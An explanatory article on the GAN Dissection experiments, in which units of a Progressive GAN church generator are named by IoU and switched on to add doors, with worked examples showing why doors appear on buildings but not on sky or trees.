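# Why object units in GAN scene generators add doors only where doors belong

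## Scene generators and the units inside them

*GAN Dissection* (Bau, Zhu and colleagues, 2018) found 20 units in an image generator that draw doors in its pictures of churches. Forcing those units on at one spot on a building could add a door there, in a size and style that suited the building, but doing the same in the sky or on a tree almost never added one.

### Two networks and a pile of photographs

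An image generator of this kind is a neural network, a long chain of multiplications and additions. Training sets its adjustable numbers, called weights. The generator is one of two networks in a generative adversarial network, or GAN, a design that *Generative Adversarial Nets* (Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues, 2014) introduced. The generator turns random numbers into an image. The other network, the discriminator, receives either a real photograph or an image the generator made, and estimates the probability that it is a photograph. The paper compares the pair to counterfeiters and police. Training alternates between the two networks, and as each improves, the other's task becomes harder.

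In symbols, with $G$ for the generator, $D$ for the discriminator, $x$ for a photograph and $z$ for the random input, the two networks pull on one quantity from opposite ends:

$$\min_G \max_D \; \mathbb{E}_{x}[\log D(x)] + \mathbb{E}_{z}[\log(1 - D(G(z)))]$$

The first term rises when the discriminator gives photographs a high probability, and the second rises when it gives generated images a low one. Training adjusts the discriminator's weights to raise the sum and the generator's weights to lower it. Goodfellow and colleagues proved that, with unlimited capacity, the optimum is reached when generated images follow the same distribution as the photographs and the discriminator returns one half for every image. Real networks only approach this optimum. The objective has no term for doors, walls or sky, so a generator learns about them only because church photographs have them in some places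 and not in others.

The generator in the door experiment is a Progressive GAN, a type that Karras, Aila and colleagues developed at the chip company NVIDIA and described in *Progressive Growing of GANs for Improved Quality, Stability, and Variation* (2017). Their version mostly uses a different loss, in which the discriminator returns an unbounded score instead of a probability, but the generator and discriminator still compete in the same way. They describe the discriminator as an adaptive loss function that is discarded after training. No discriminator is present when someone forces the door units on, so whatever keeps a door out of the sky must be in the generator's weights.

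The photographs came from *LSUN*, a collection of images sorted by scene and object type. Yu, Seff and colleagues (2015) built it by searching Google Images for the name of each scene type combined with 696 adjectives such as "messy" and "sunny". Crowd workers then answered yes-or-no questions such as "Is this a kitchen?" about a sample of the images, and a classifier trained on their answers sorted most of the rest. Each image is therefore labeled only with its category, and nobody outlined objects such as doors or trees. Karras and colleagues also trained a separate network for each category, so the generator doesn't even receive a category label such as "church" as input.

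*Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (2020), a follow-up by Bau, Zhu and colleagues to the 2018 paper, gives the number of church photographs as 1.26 million. That looks like a misplaced decimal point. The dataset catalogue of TensorFlow, a machine-learning library, lists 126,227 training images, as does *Swapping Autoencoder for Deep Image Manipulation* (2020), and the follow-up's figure of 2.21 million kitchens matches the catalogue. The church generator was trained on fewer photographs than the catalogue lists. Bau and colleagues used networks that Karras and colleagues had already trained, and the training set for every LSUN category except bedrooms and dogs was 100,000 images plus their mirror images.

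### From 512 numbers to a church

The church generator turns 512 random numbers into a 256×256-pixel colour image through 15 convolutional layers. The first layer produces a 4×4 grid with 512 values at each location, one per unit. After each pair of layers, an upsampling step copies every cell of the grid into a 2×2 block, doubling its width and height, until the grid matches the image's resolution.

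| Layers | Grid of locations | Image pixels per location |
|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | 4×4 | 64×64 |
| 3–4 | 8×8 | 32×32 |
| 5–6 | 16×16 | 16×16 |
| 7–8 | 32×32 | 8×8 |
| 9–10 | 64×64 | 4×4 |
| 11–12 | 128×128 | 2×2 |
| 13–14 | 256×256 | 1×1 |
| 15 (red, green and blue output) | 256×256 | 1×1 |

The network is called "progressive" because it grows during training. Karras and colleagues began with only the 4×4 layers and a discriminator of matching size, trained them on shrunken photographs, and then faded in finer layers a pair at a time. The coarse layers fit the large-scale structure before the layers for fine detail are added, although all layers keep changing until training ends.

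A unit is one channel of a layer, and it computes its value in the same way at every location. It takes the values of all units in the layer below within a 3×3 block of cells around that location, multiplies each by a learned weight and adds them up. If the sum is negative, the network shrinks it to a fifth. A normalization step then divides the values at a location by their root mean square:

$$b^{j} = \frac{a^{j}}{\sqrt{\frac{1}{N}\sum_{k}(a^{k})^2 + \epsilon}}$$

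Here $a^{j}$ is the raw value of unit $j$ at the location, $N$ is the number of units in the layer, and $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. If one unit's raw value goes up, the normalized values of all the other units at that location go down.

A filter applies the same weights everywhere in the picture, from the top, where sky tends to be, to the bottom, where doors tend to be. So if forcing the same values produces a door in one place and nothing in another, the difference has to come from the other activations at and around the two places, or from the edge of the grid, where the 3×3 block runs over the border.

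The door experiment uses layer 4, which has 512 units on an 8×8 grid, or 32,768 activation values per image. In a 256×256 image, each of the 64 grid locations corresponds to a patch of 32×32 pixels. Forcing 20 door units at one location changes 20 of the 32,768 values. Bau et al. and Karras et al. give different unit counts for the late layers, but they agree on 512 units for layer 4.

Each layer-4 location corresponds to a patch of 32×32 pixels in the image, but its influence extends well beyond that patch. Every 3×3 convolution after layer 4 widens the affected region by one cell on each side, and every upsampling step doubles its width. By the output, one layer-4 location can affect a square up to 156 pixels wide, more than half the width of the image. Conversely, the colour of a single pixel can depend on as many as 5×5 layer-4 locations. The later layers can therefore combine a forced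 signal with signals from a wide area around it.

### How a unit gets the name of an object

Training does not label a generator's units. To find out whether a unit is related to doors, Bau and colleagues had to locate the doors in thousands of unlabelled images. They used a segmenter, a second network that assigns object classes to the pixels of an image and that played no part in training the generator. Tete Xiao and colleagues presented this segmenter in *Unified Perceptual Parsing for Scene Understanding* (2018). It was trained on ADE20K, a set of annotated scene photographs, and distinguished 336 object classes in the 2018 experiments.

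The comparison runs as follows. The generator makes an image, and along the way each layer-4 unit produces an 8×8 map of activations. The procedure enlarges that map to 256×256 and keeps only the pixels where it exceeds a threshold, which leaves a mask of where the unit is strongly active. The segmenter supplies a second mask for the object class. The score is the intersection over union (IoU), the number of pixels in both masks divided by the number in at least one of them:

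$$\text{IoU}_{u,c} = \frac{\mathbb{E}_z\,|(r_u^{\uparrow} > t_{u,c}) \wedge s_c(x)|}{\mathbb{E}_z\,|(r_u^{\uparrow} > t_{u,c}) \vee s_c(x)|}$$

where $r_u^{\uparrow}$ is the enlarged map of unit $u$, $t_{u,c}$ the threshold, $s_c(x)$ the segmenter's mask for class $c$ in the generated image $x$, and $\mathbb{E}_z$ an average over random inputs. The unit takes the name of the class on which it scores highest.

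To score well, a unit must be active on doors and inactive elsewhere. Suppose the segmenter marks 1,200 pixels of a generated church as door, and a unit's mask covers 1,500 pixels, 900 of them on the door. The union is 1,200 + 1,500 − 900 = 1,800 pixels, so the IoU is 900 / 1,800 = 0.5. The formula pools pixels over many images before dividing. If the same unit is also active on 1,200 pixels of a second church with no visible door, the intersection stays at 900, the union grows to 3,000 and the IoU drops to 0.3.

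The scores depend on the threshold. In 2018 Bau and colleagues chose it separately for each pair of unit and class, at the level where the unit's mask is most informative about the object's mask, measured as their mutual information divided by their joint entropy. In 2020 they used a simpler rule, the level that a unit exceeds at only 1% of positions. Under that rule, a class that fills 10% of the pixels can never score above 0.1, however well the unit tracks it, so scores from the two papers are not comparable.

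Unit 65 in layer 3 of a generator for dining rooms is among the best-known examples. It matched tables with an IoU of 0.34 over 1,000 images, which means that about half of the unit's mask and half of the table mask would overlap if the two had equal areas. This is respectable for an 8×8 map, which cannot follow the outline of a table leg. The segmenter itself reaches a mean IoU of only 0.234 for objects on its own test images. The tables that unit 65 picked out differed in colour, material, shape, viewpoint and clutter, which suggests that the unit does not merely repeat one pattern of pixels. In total, 31 of the 512 units in that layer matched tables or parts of tables.

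The project page for *GAN Dissection* (Bau, Zhu and colleagues, 2019) lists layer-4 units in the church generator for trees (unit 365), domes (43), grass (14) and towers (276).

"Object unit" is a loose term. When Bau and colleagues compared scene types in 2018, they counted a unit as matching a class if its IoU was at least 0.05 and its pixel accuracy was above 0.75. They also checked the names against human judgement for layer 4 of a living-room generator. Crowd workers looked at the image patches on which each unit was most active and described them in a word or two. For 201 of the 512 units, at least half of the descriptions used the same word. The automatic method confidently named 154 of those 201 units, and most raters in a second round accepted 149 of the 154 names as accurate. The names are therefore mostly accurate for units that people describe consistently, but the workers did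 not reach that level of agreement on the other 311 units, about 60% of the layer.

### Which layers have object units

Object units cluster in the middle of the network. In the living-room generator, the first layer had almost none, apart from two units that tended to match the ceiling. Many units in layers 4 to 7 matched objects or parts of objects, with the greatest variety in layers 4 to 6. From layer 10 onward, the units matched materials, edges and colours. In 2020, Bau and colleagues found a similar pattern in a kitchen generator, where object units peaked at layer 5, with 19 units for whole objects and 41 for parts. An image classifier they examined in the same way had most of its object units in its last convolutional layers.

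Some of the decline after the peak may occur because later layers have fewer units. Layers 1 to 6 have 512 units each, and the number then halves with each further pair of layers. This cannot explain the rise before the peak. Both counts come from indoor scenes, so they support choosing layer 4 for churches only by analogy.

### Coinciding with doors and causing them

All of this shows where units are active, but a unit can be active on doors without drawing them. As Bau and colleagues point out, a generator reverses the order found in a classifier, where units respond to an existing image. A generator's unit takes its value before the image exists, so it cannot be detecting a door. This order allows the unit to cause the door, but other arrangements would give the same IoU. For instance, two units in layer 4 that take their values from the same activity in layer 3 could both be labeled "door",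 even if later layers used one to produce the door and made almost no use of the other.

An object may not depend on a unit even if the unit matches it well. In the kitchen generator, the peak activation of unit 314 alone was enough to predict with 78.2% accuracy whether an image would contain a large window. Yet the generator often produced large windows while unit 314 was inactive, so other units can presumably draw them too. Labelling can identify candidates for the units that draw doors. Finding out whether they do requires changing their activations, leaving the rest of the layer as it was, and looking at the resulting image.

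## Switching on object units and measuring the effect

To test whether a set of units produces doors, Bau and colleagues run the generator through layer 4, overwrite some of that layer's activations, and let the remaining layers finish the image. The segmenter then measures how much of the image is door. The random input and the weights stay the same, so any difference from the unaltered image comes from the overwritten values.

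### Splitting a layer in two

Let $h$ be the first four layers and $f$ all the later ones. The random input $z$ gives the layer-4 activations $r = h(z)$, and these give the image $x = f(r)$. Because the later layers receive only $r$, the information that determines whether an image has a door must be in these 32,768 activations. The open question is whether that information is in a few units or spread across the whole layer.

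An intervention picks a set of units $U$ and a set of locations $P$. This divides the activations into a forced part, $r_{U,P}$, and an unforced part, $r_{\overline{U,P}}$, which contains everything else. The same random input then yields three images:

$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{original:}\quad & x = f(r_{U,P},\; r_{\overline{U,P}})\\
\text{ablation:}\quad & x_a = f(0,\; r_{\overline{U,P}})\\
\text{insertion:}\quad & x_i = f(k,\; r_{\overline{U,P}})
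\end{aligned}
$$

Ablation replaces the forced part with zeros. Insertion replaces it with $k$, a list of fixed values, one per unit.

When 20 door units are forced at a single location, the other 492 units at that location and all 512 units at the other 63 locations keep the values the generator had computed for the wall, tree or sky that was going to be there. This is true only in layer 4. From layer 5 onward, any activation that depends on the forced location can change.

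Ablation sets a unit to zero, which counts as "off" by convention. A unit's activation can be below zero, because the network shrinks negative sums instead of setting them to zero. Ablation therefore lowers the activation where it was positive and raises it slightly where it was negative.

Bau and colleagues count a set of units as causing an object if the object appears in $x_i$ and disappears from $x_a$. Units that only coincide with doors don't meet this criterion, even if their IoU is high.

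Testing units one at a time can still mislead. If either of two units is enough to produce a door, ablating one leaves the door in place because the other is still active. If the door needs both units, inserting only one adds no door. Bau and colleagues found that objects tend to depend on more than one unit, which is why they ablate and insert units in sets.

### The average causal effect

An insertion that adds a door to one church may do nothing in the next, so the measure has to be an average. For units $U$ and object class $c$, the average causal effect (ACE) is

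$$\delta_{U \to c} = \mathbb{E}_{z,P}[s_c(x_i)] - \mathbb{E}_{z,P}[s_c(x_a)]$$

where $s_c(x)$ is the presence of class $c$ at the locations $P$ according to the segmenter, and $\mathbb{E}_{z,P}$ is an average over random inputs and locations. Bau and colleagues adopt the measure from work on causal inference by Paul Holland and Judea Pearl. In a drug trial, each patient either takes the drug or does not, and researchers have to estimate the effect by comparing groups. A generator is easier to study, because one random input yields both versions of the same church.

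The original image does not appear in the formula. Adding and subtracting its door area splits the ACE into two parts:

$$\delta_{U \to c} = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}[s_c(x_i)] - \mathbb{E}[s_c(x)]}_{\text{added by insertion}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}[s_c(x)] - \mathbb{E}[s_c(x_a)]}_{\text{removed by ablation}}$$

Doors cover far less of a church picture than sky does, so even a perfect set of door units would have a small ACE. To compare rare classes with common ones, Bau and colleagues divide the ACE by $\mathbb{E}_{z,P}[s_c(x)]$, the average amount of the object in unaltered images.

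This example uses invented numbers for five locations. Each number is the share of that location's patch that the segmenter labels as door.

| Location (invented data) | Original | After insertion | After ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing door | 40% | 50% | 10% |
| Wall with a window | 0% | 30% | 0% |
| Bare wall | 0% | 10% | 0% |
| Tree | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Sky | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| **Average** | **8%** | **18%** | **2%** |

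The ACE before normalisation is 0.18 − 0.02 = 0.16. Dividing by the original door coverage of 0.08 gives 2, so the gap between "on" and "off" is twice the amount of door the images normally contain. Insertion contributes 0.10 / 0.08 = 1.25 and ablation contributes 0.06 / 0.08 = 0.75. The ablation part can be at most 1, which would mean every door had been removed. If the object were trees covering 32% of the original patches, the same gap of 0.16 would give a normalised ACE of 0.5.

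The average doesn't show where the doors appear. If another set of units added 10 percentage points of door at each of the five locations, including the sky, and had the same effect under ablation, its average after insertion would also be 18% and its ACE would be identical. Distinguishing the two sets requires averaging separately over walls, trees and sky, which gives a conditional effect for each background.

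The definition also counts only the door area at $P$, so it leaves out any part of an inserted door that extends into neighbouring patches.

### The value that insertion uses

Bau and colleagues describe $k$ as a big constant specific to the object class. In a short version of the work, *On the Units of GANs* (Bau, Zhu and colleagues, 2019), they say more plainly that insertion sets the door units to their mean activation at locations where doors are present. The mean is weighted by how much of each location is door. With $w_p$ for the share of location $p$ that the object covers, and sums that run over many generated images, this amounts to

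$$k_u = \frac{\sum_{z,p} w_p \, r_{u,p}}{\sum_{z,p} w_p}$$

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a unit has activation 6 at a location that is 75% door and activation 2 at a location that is 25% door. The weighted mean is (0.75 × 6 + 0.25 × 2) / (0.75 + 0.25) = 5, while the plain mean is 4. The weighting gives little influence to locations that a door barely touches.

For a door unit, $k$ is high compared with the unit's activation in most of the picture but ordinary for a place with a door. It is the same for every church and location, so if one inserted door is tall and wooden and another is small and dark, the inserted values cannot explain the difference. But because $k$ is an average over many doors, it may not match any actual door or suit a patch of sky.

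The list $k$ has an entry for each of the 512 units, including those unrelated to doors. A unit that is active on sky will have a low entry, because it is usually low where there is a door. Forcing all 512 units to $k$ at one location therefore replaces everything there with the average content of a door location. Bau and colleagues report that this tends to produce the object strongly. The remaining step is to find the few units that account for most of the effect.

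### Choosing 20 units out of 512

The search makes sense only for objects that some units already match. *Visualizing and Understanding Generative Adversarial Networks*, by Bau, Zhu and colleagues, reports seven such object classes in layer 4 of the church generator: grass, trees, sky, doors, roads, windows and steps.

Trying every set of door units is out of the question. There are about 4 × 10³⁵ ways to pick 20 units from 512, and each would need its own batch of test images. Bau and colleagues replaced the yes-or-no choice with a dial. Every unit $u$ gets a weight $\alpha_u$ between 0 and 1 that sets how far the intervention goes. At a chosen location, the unit's activation $r_u$ becomes

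$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{partial ablation:}\quad & (1-\alpha_u)\, r_u\\
\text{partial insertion:}\quad & \alpha_u k_u + (1-\alpha_u)\, r_u
\end{aligned}
$$

A weight of 0 leaves the unit unchanged, and a weight of 1 gives the full ablation or insertion. For example, a hypothetical unit with activation 2, $k_u = 10$ and weight 0.25 goes to 1.5 under partial ablation and to 4 under partial insertion.

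This makes gradient descent possible. The later generator layers and the segmenter form a chain of differentiable operations, so we can calculate how a small change in each of the 512 weights would affect the amount of door. The segmenter has to supply a graded score for "door", because a hard yes or no provides no useful gradient. The search adjusts only the 512 weights and leaves the generator unchanged.

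The weights start from the IoU scores of the labelling stage. Each unit's door IoU, divided by the highest door IoU in the layer, is its starting weight:

$$\alpha_u = \frac{\text{IoU}_{u,c}}{\max_v \text{IoU}_{v,c}}$$

The best-matching unit thus starts at 1, and a unit with a quarter of its IoU starts at 0.25. Gradient descent then looks for the weights that minimise

$$-\delta_{\alpha \to c} + \lambda \lVert \alpha \rVert_2$$

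The first term is the negative of the ACE, computed from the partial interventions, so lowering it raises the ACE. The second term penalizes the overall size of the weights, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. $\lVert \alpha \rVert_2$ is the square root of the sum of the squared weights, which is about 4.5 when 20 weights are 1 and the rest are 0, and about 22.6 when all 512 are 1. Without a penalty, a unit with no effect on doors could keep whatever weight it started with. Each step uses a new sample of random inputs and locations, and Bau and colleagues then clamp every weight to the range from 0 to 1.

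This kind of penalty shrinks weights but does not fix the number of units in the set, since a unit that helps only a little can keep a small weight. Bau and colleagues therefore rank the units by final weight, keep the top 20 and set the other 492 weights to zero. They describe this last step in two slightly different ways. In the supplement they keep the top 20 weights, which would leave a unit with weight 0.8 only partly forced, while in the main text they set the 20 door units to the fixed mean value for doors, equivalent to giving each a weight of 1.

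Bau and colleagues used 20 units for every object and generator so that they could compare them on an equal basis, not because they estimated that 20 units draw doors. In layer 4 of the living-room generator, 65 units matched sofas. When the researchers ablated larger and larger sets of tree units in the church generator, the trees kept shrinking while the buildings remained. That suggests that importance declines gradually down the ranking, with no clean break between tree units and the rest.

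The starting values also matter, because gradient descent moves from them in small steps and need not reach the best possible set of units. A unit that helps to draw doors but matches them poorly starts near 0, so its value has to rise, while a unit that matches them well already starts near 1. The final ranking measures causal effect, but IoU may still have some influence on it.

### Training only where a door can appear

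No door appears in most of the sky, grass and trees of a church picture, whatever the weights are, so these locations give gradient descent almost no signal. Bau and colleagues therefore built each training batch so that half of the locations had a door that ablation could remove, and the other half had no door but would gain one if all 512 units were set to $k$.

For evaluation they dropped this filter. They measured ablation by turning the units off across the entire image, and insertion by turning them on at single locations sampled uniformly from the grid. Uniform sampling can make the average insertion effect small even when the effect is strong where doors belong. Suppose, with invented figures, that a door can appear at one location in ten, and that insertion fills 30% of the patch there and nothing elsewhere. The average would be 30% over the insertion half of the training locations,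 but 3% over uniformly sampled ones.

Training rewarded units only for adding doors where doors were already possible. If some other set of 20 units could draw a door in the sky, perhaps with values other than $k$, this search had little chance of finding it. The failure of these 20 units at these values therefore does not prove that no change to layer 4 could put a door there. For the same reason, the gap between walls and sky may be wider than it would be for units that had not been tuned on walls.

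The bias is limited, though, because Bau and colleagues did not exclude sky by hand. They selected locations for the training pool based on the generator's response, so sky locations would have been included if overwriting all 512 units had produced doors there. Overwriting all the units erases everything the generator had computed for that location. If no door appears even then, the location's former content cannot be what prevents one. The cause must lie in the surrounding locations, the position on the grid or the values in $k$.

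Uniform evaluation also ensures that the comparison between backgrounds does not undersample sky and trees, because the selection affected which units Bau and colleagues tested but not where they tested them.

### The simpler procedure of 2020

Two years later, Bau and colleagues repeated the door experiment on layer 4 of a church generator of the same type, without searching over weights. They set each of the 20 units with the highest door IoU to $t_u$, the top-1% level also used as the IoU threshold. They did this at every location of the 8×8 grid in 10,000 random images, for a total of 640,000 insertions, and used a segmenter to count the new door pixels.

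| | 2018 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking of units | Weights trained on the ACE, starting from door IoU | Door IoU |
| Units forced | 20 | 20 |
| Forced value | Mean activation where doors occur ($k$) | Level the unit exceeds at 1% of positions ($t_u$) |
| Locations tested | Uniform sample | Every location in 10,000 images |

The 2020 ranking uses a 1% threshold for every unit, so all the masks cover the same share of positions. The total door area is also the same for all units, so the IoU depends only on how much a unit's mask overlaps with doors. The 20 door units are therefore those whose strongest 1% of activations fall on doors most often.

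Ranking by IoU favours units that are active where doors appear, whether or not the later layers use them to draw anything. A unit that merely accompanies doors can therefore be among the 20 chosen, which would weaken the insertion. Ranking by ACE favours units that change the image, even if their maps match doors less closely, but it tunes the set to places where a door can be added and to one particular segmenter. Gradient descent raises whatever the segmenter scores as door, which may include patterns that a person would not call a door. This risk is limited because only 512 weights are adjusted, all confined between 0 and 1. The 2020 ranking avoids it, although it still relies on a segmenter to find the doors and count the new pixels.

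Units chosen by IoU did have a causal effect, at least for trees. When Bau and colleagues ablated the 20 units that matched trees best, the tree area in 10,000 generated images fell by 53.3%.

The inserted values differ in a similar way. $k$ depends on a unit's activation at doors, while $t_u$ depends on its activation at all positions. Either can be larger. For example, if a unit has activation 10 at half of all door locations and 0 everywhere else, $k$ is 5. If doors cover 4% of positions, the unit is at 10 in 2% of positions, and $t_u$ is 10, twice as high as $k$. If doors cover 1%, the unit is at 10 in 0.5% of positions, and $t_u$ is 0. Real units vary more smoothly, but some of the 20 may well have received a higher value in 2020 than in 2018, and others a lower one.

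In both versions, door units can add doors to buildings but hardly ever to trees or sky. The agreement matters because each procedure helps rule out an alternative explanation for the other's result. Tuning on walls might explain why the 2018 units fail in the sky, but not why the 2020 units do, since nobody tuned those on the results of any insertion. The 2020 units might fail because they only accompany doors and are too weak to draw one in a difficult place, but the 2018 search selected units for their effect. The result probably doesn't depend on one exact choice of inserted value either, since it held when $t_u$ replaced $k$.

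The 2020 experiment still falls short of an independent replication. Bau and colleagues describe the 2020 paper on their project page as an update of their own methods. Both experiments force 20 units in layer 4 of a Progressive GAN trained on LSUN churches, and both count doors with a segmenter of the same design. The two sets of units may also overlap heavily, since the ACE search starts from IoU scores. A peculiarity of this type of generator, or a segmenter's failure to detect doors in odd places, would affect both results.

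## Where doors can and cannot be added

The door units add doors to buildings and almost never to trees or the sky. In 2020, Bau and colleagues found that doors were especially easy to add where a building already had a window.

### One location at a time

Each trial forces the door units on at one location and counts the new door pixels. These counts are then averaged separately for each type of object that originally occupied the location, such as windows or trees.

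The 640,000 trials of 2020 came from 10,000 church images, with 64 trials on each. Trials on the same image share the same sky, trees and walls, so they are far from independent. The effective sample size is therefore closer to 10,000, which is still large enough that chance is an unlikely explanation for a wide gap between walls and sky.

Sorting patches by background is imprecise because a patch of 32×32 pixels can contain several things. Along a roofline, the upper half may be sky and the lower half wall. If that patch is counted as sky and a door appears in its lower half, a door on a wall raises the average for sky. Counting a patch of mostly sky as wall lowers the average for walls. Both errors make the backgrounds look more alike than they are, so they may hide part of a difference but are unlikely to create one.

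### Results for each background

Bau and colleagues show the averages as bar charts but don't give the values in the text of either paper. Their written descriptions put the backgrounds in a rough order.

| What the location showed before | 2018 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Existing window | Doors can be added, a particularly plausible place | Doors can be added, the best place named |
| Brick | Doors can be added, a particularly plausible place | Not mentioned |
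| Building in general | Doors can be added | Doors can be added easily |
| Tree | No doors | Almost no doors |
| Sky | No doors | Almost no doors |

The rows overlap, since windows and bricks belong to buildings. Windows are better places for a door than buildings in general, and both are far better than trees or sky. It is unclear from the descriptions whether brick is better than a window, or a tree better than the sky. In the 2019 summary of a talk on the same experiment, Bau and colleagues again single out an existing window as a particularly good place for a door. In his doctoral thesis, *Dissection of Deep Neural Networks* (2021), Bau also lists grass among the places where no door appears, but he gives no figure for it.

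The failures are probably not as absolute as the 2018 wording suggests. The 2020 paper calls it "nearly impossible" to add a door to a tree or the sky, and Bau and colleagues write on their project page that trying typically has no effect. With this many trials, there is room for exceptions. If 300,000 of the 640,000 insertions fell on trees and sky, and one in a thousand added a door, 300 pictures would have a misplaced door, yet the bar for the average effect would look empty. Some of the exceptions could also be segmenter errors.

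Activating door units does not add a door everywhere on a building. In 2018, Bau and colleagues marked every location in several church images where doing so added door pixels. Most locations stayed unmarked, and one church had two separate places where door pixels appeared. An average for "building" therefore mixes places where a door appears with places where none does.

An example from 2020 suggests that whether a door can be added depends on the location within the image, and not just on an overall style set by the random input. Bau and colleagues turned on the door units at two locations in each of two churches. Three of the four insertions produced a door, and the fourth, on a tree, produced none. One church therefore had both a success and a failure with the same random input.

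### Why windows are an informative case

A door inserted over a window can replace it, even though the insertion leaves 492 units unchanged. Unless the door units and window units largely overlap, those 492 include most of the units that would have drawn the window. When the door is inserted over a tree, the units that draw the tree also keep their values, but in that case the tree remains.

Whether an object already at a location blocks a door there depends on which object it is or what surrounds it. A window is usually an opening in a wall, and many of the activations around it would be much the same if the opening were a door. This plausibly explains the advantage of windows over trees, but the comparison between backgrounds cannot confirm it, because windows and trees differ both in their surroundings and in their own activations.

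The segmenter may exaggerate the advantage of windows over bare walls as places to add doors. In a 256×256 image, a dark arched opening can pass for a window or a door, and a small change in shape might switch the label. Every pixel that switches counts as new door, even if a person would see the same opening as before. On a bare wall, the insertion has to create an opening before the segmenter can label it a door. This relabelling could affect the order of windows and walls, but it has little effect on the contrast between buildings and sky.

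### What a single average conceals

For a background $b$, the conditional effect is

$$\tau_b = \mathbb{E}_{z,p}\big[\, s_{\text{door}}(x_i) - s_{\text{door}}(x) \;\big|\; B(z,p) = b \,\big]$$

Here $x$ and $x_i$ are again the images before and after insertion, and $s_{\text{door}}$ is the share of the patch labelled as door. $B(z,p)$ is the class that the unaltered image shows at location $p$, and the vertical bar restricts the average to locations where that class is $b$. The overall average is a weighted sum of these effects, with $\pi_b$ for the share of locations that have background $b$:

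$$\bar{\tau} = \sum_b \pi_b \, \tau_b$$

In the invented figures below, the units add doors only to buildings.

| Background (invented data) | Share of locations | Conditional effect |
|---|---|---|
| Window | 10% | 0.30 |
| Wall | 30% | 0.15 |
| Sky | 60% | 0 |
| **Average over all locations** | | **0.075** |

The weighted sum is 0.10 × 0.30 + 0.30 × 0.15 + 0.60 × 0 = 0.075, or about 77 pixels of new door in a patch of 1,024 pixels. No location type has an effect of that size. Window patches gain about 307 pixels, wall patches gain about 154, and sky patches gain none.

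The overall average also depends on how much of each background the pictures contain. If the same generator produced close-up views, with windows at 20% of locations, walls at 50% and sky at 30%, the average would rise to 0.135, even though the units would be no better at adding doors to any given background. Overall averages are therefore a poor basis for comparing generators trained on different scenes, since a collection of photographs with a lot of sky lowers the average even if the units work equally well.

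A conditional effect can conceal things in its turn. An effect of 0.30 on windows could mean that every insertion fills 30% of the patch with door. It could also mean that half of the insertions fail and the other half fill 60% of the patch. In symbols, with the small simplification that insertion never removes any door,

$$\tau_b = \Pr(\text{new door} \mid b) \times \mathbb{E}[\text{area of new door} \mid \text{new door},\, b]$$

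Windows may average the most new door pixels because insertion succeeds there more often, because the resulting doors are larger, or both. A pixel count can't separate these possibilities. The ambiguity hardly matters for the sky, where an average near zero means that doors are either very rare or tiny.

The 2018 chart reports average causal effects, which compare insertion with ablation, whereas the 2020 experiment counts newly added door pixels. For a patch of bare wall, tree or sky, this makes practically no difference, because there is no door for ablation to remove. Where a door is already present, the average causal effect also includes the door area that disappears when the units are set to zero, so a high value need not mean that insertion added much. The 2018 chart divides every bar by the same number, the average amount of door in unaltered images, so the order of the backgrounds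 doesn't change.

### The door changes with the building

The doors that do appear vary a great deal from one building to the next. In 2018, Bau and colleagues showed doors inserted into five buildings and reported that each door's orientation, size, material and style matched the building around it. In the examples on their project page, a big stone wall gets a big, heavy door that faces left, and a little hut gets a small curtain door that faces right.

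The forced values never change, so the door's direction and material must come from the activations that the insertion left alone. The forced units seem to determine that there will be a door, and the rest of the layer seems to determine what kind. If the forced units held a fixed picture of a door seen from the front, the door would look wrong on a wall that recedes to the left.

A match in orientation between an added door and its surroundings reveals more about the generator than a match in colour. The wall's colour could simply carry over into the door, because neighbouring pixels depend on many of the same activations. For the orientation to match, the door's top and bottom edges have to slant with the perspective of the façade. The generator must either have computed something about that perspective by layer 4 or be able to compute it in later layers from the activations around the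 door.

The evidence that inserted doors adapt to their buildings is weaker than the evidence that whether a door can be added depends on the background. Bau and colleagues support adaptation with example pictures, which readers must judge by eye. The segmenter counts door pixels but doesn't measure whether a door suits its building. A stricter test would show people the same building with an inserted door and with a door taken from another church, and ask which door belongs there. The adaptation in the examples is unlikely to be coincidence, but the examples don't show how often an inserted door fits its building badly.

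### Larger doors and new doors

In one of the 2018 examples, the church already had a door, and forcing the units on made it larger rather than creating a second one. Bau and colleagues present this as one way to add door pixels, and it should be counted as such, but enlarging a door is different from making one appear in a blank wall.

The average increase in door pixels combines enlarged doors with new ones. Suppose a 400-pixel door in one church grows to 700 pixels, while a new 300-pixel door appears in a wall of another church. Both changes add 300 pixels, so a reader who takes the average as a rate of successful door creation would count the first church as a success too, even though it still has only one door. Counting the separate door regions in each picture, as well as the pixels, would distinguish the two cases.

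Enlarging an existing door can also affect patches that showed no door. A forced location on the wall beside a door may widen that door, and if the unaltered patch was all wall, the new door pixels count towards the effect for walls. This could explain part of the advantage of buildings over trees and sky, since existing doors are on buildings. It can't explain all of it, because doors also appeared on buildings where there were none before.

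Forcing the units at an existing door does not necessarily enlarge it. At the centre of a large, clear door, some units may already be above the average value used in 2018, so setting them to that average would lower them. Faint or partial doors are therefore likely to become stronger, while some prominent ones become slightly weaker.

### Trees and domes

Bau and colleagues also inserted trees and domes, but they present these as examples and give no averages for different backgrounds. In the 2018 paper, they took the units whose ablation removes trees from church pictures and forced them on at other locations. The units produced different trees in different places, each visually compatible with its surroundings. Doors adapt in a similar way. However, the examples do not show where trees fail to appear, and finding where doors fail to appear required a systematic test.

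The dome example comes from GANPaint, an interactive program that lets a user choose an object and brush over part of a generated picture. The program forces that object's 20 units on wherever the user has brushed. In the 2020 paper, Bau and colleagues show a user adding a dome to a church with a steeple. The dome replaces the steeple, as a door replaces a window, and is joined to the building below. However, a brush stroke can cover several grid locations, so the program may apply a stronger intervention than the single-location test for doors.

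Domes are a useful second case because individual units match them much less closely than they match trees. In a chart of layer 4 of the church generator, Bau lists unit 43 as a match for domes with an IoU of 0.07, just above the cutoff of 0.05, while unit 157 matches trees with an IoU of 0.32. The painting example suggests that a group of units can add an object even when its typical unit matches that object only loosely. To find out whether domes are as rare as doors in the middle of the sky, researchers would need to repeat the door test with domes, covering every location and averaging separately for each background.

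### Water, other scenes and StyleGAN

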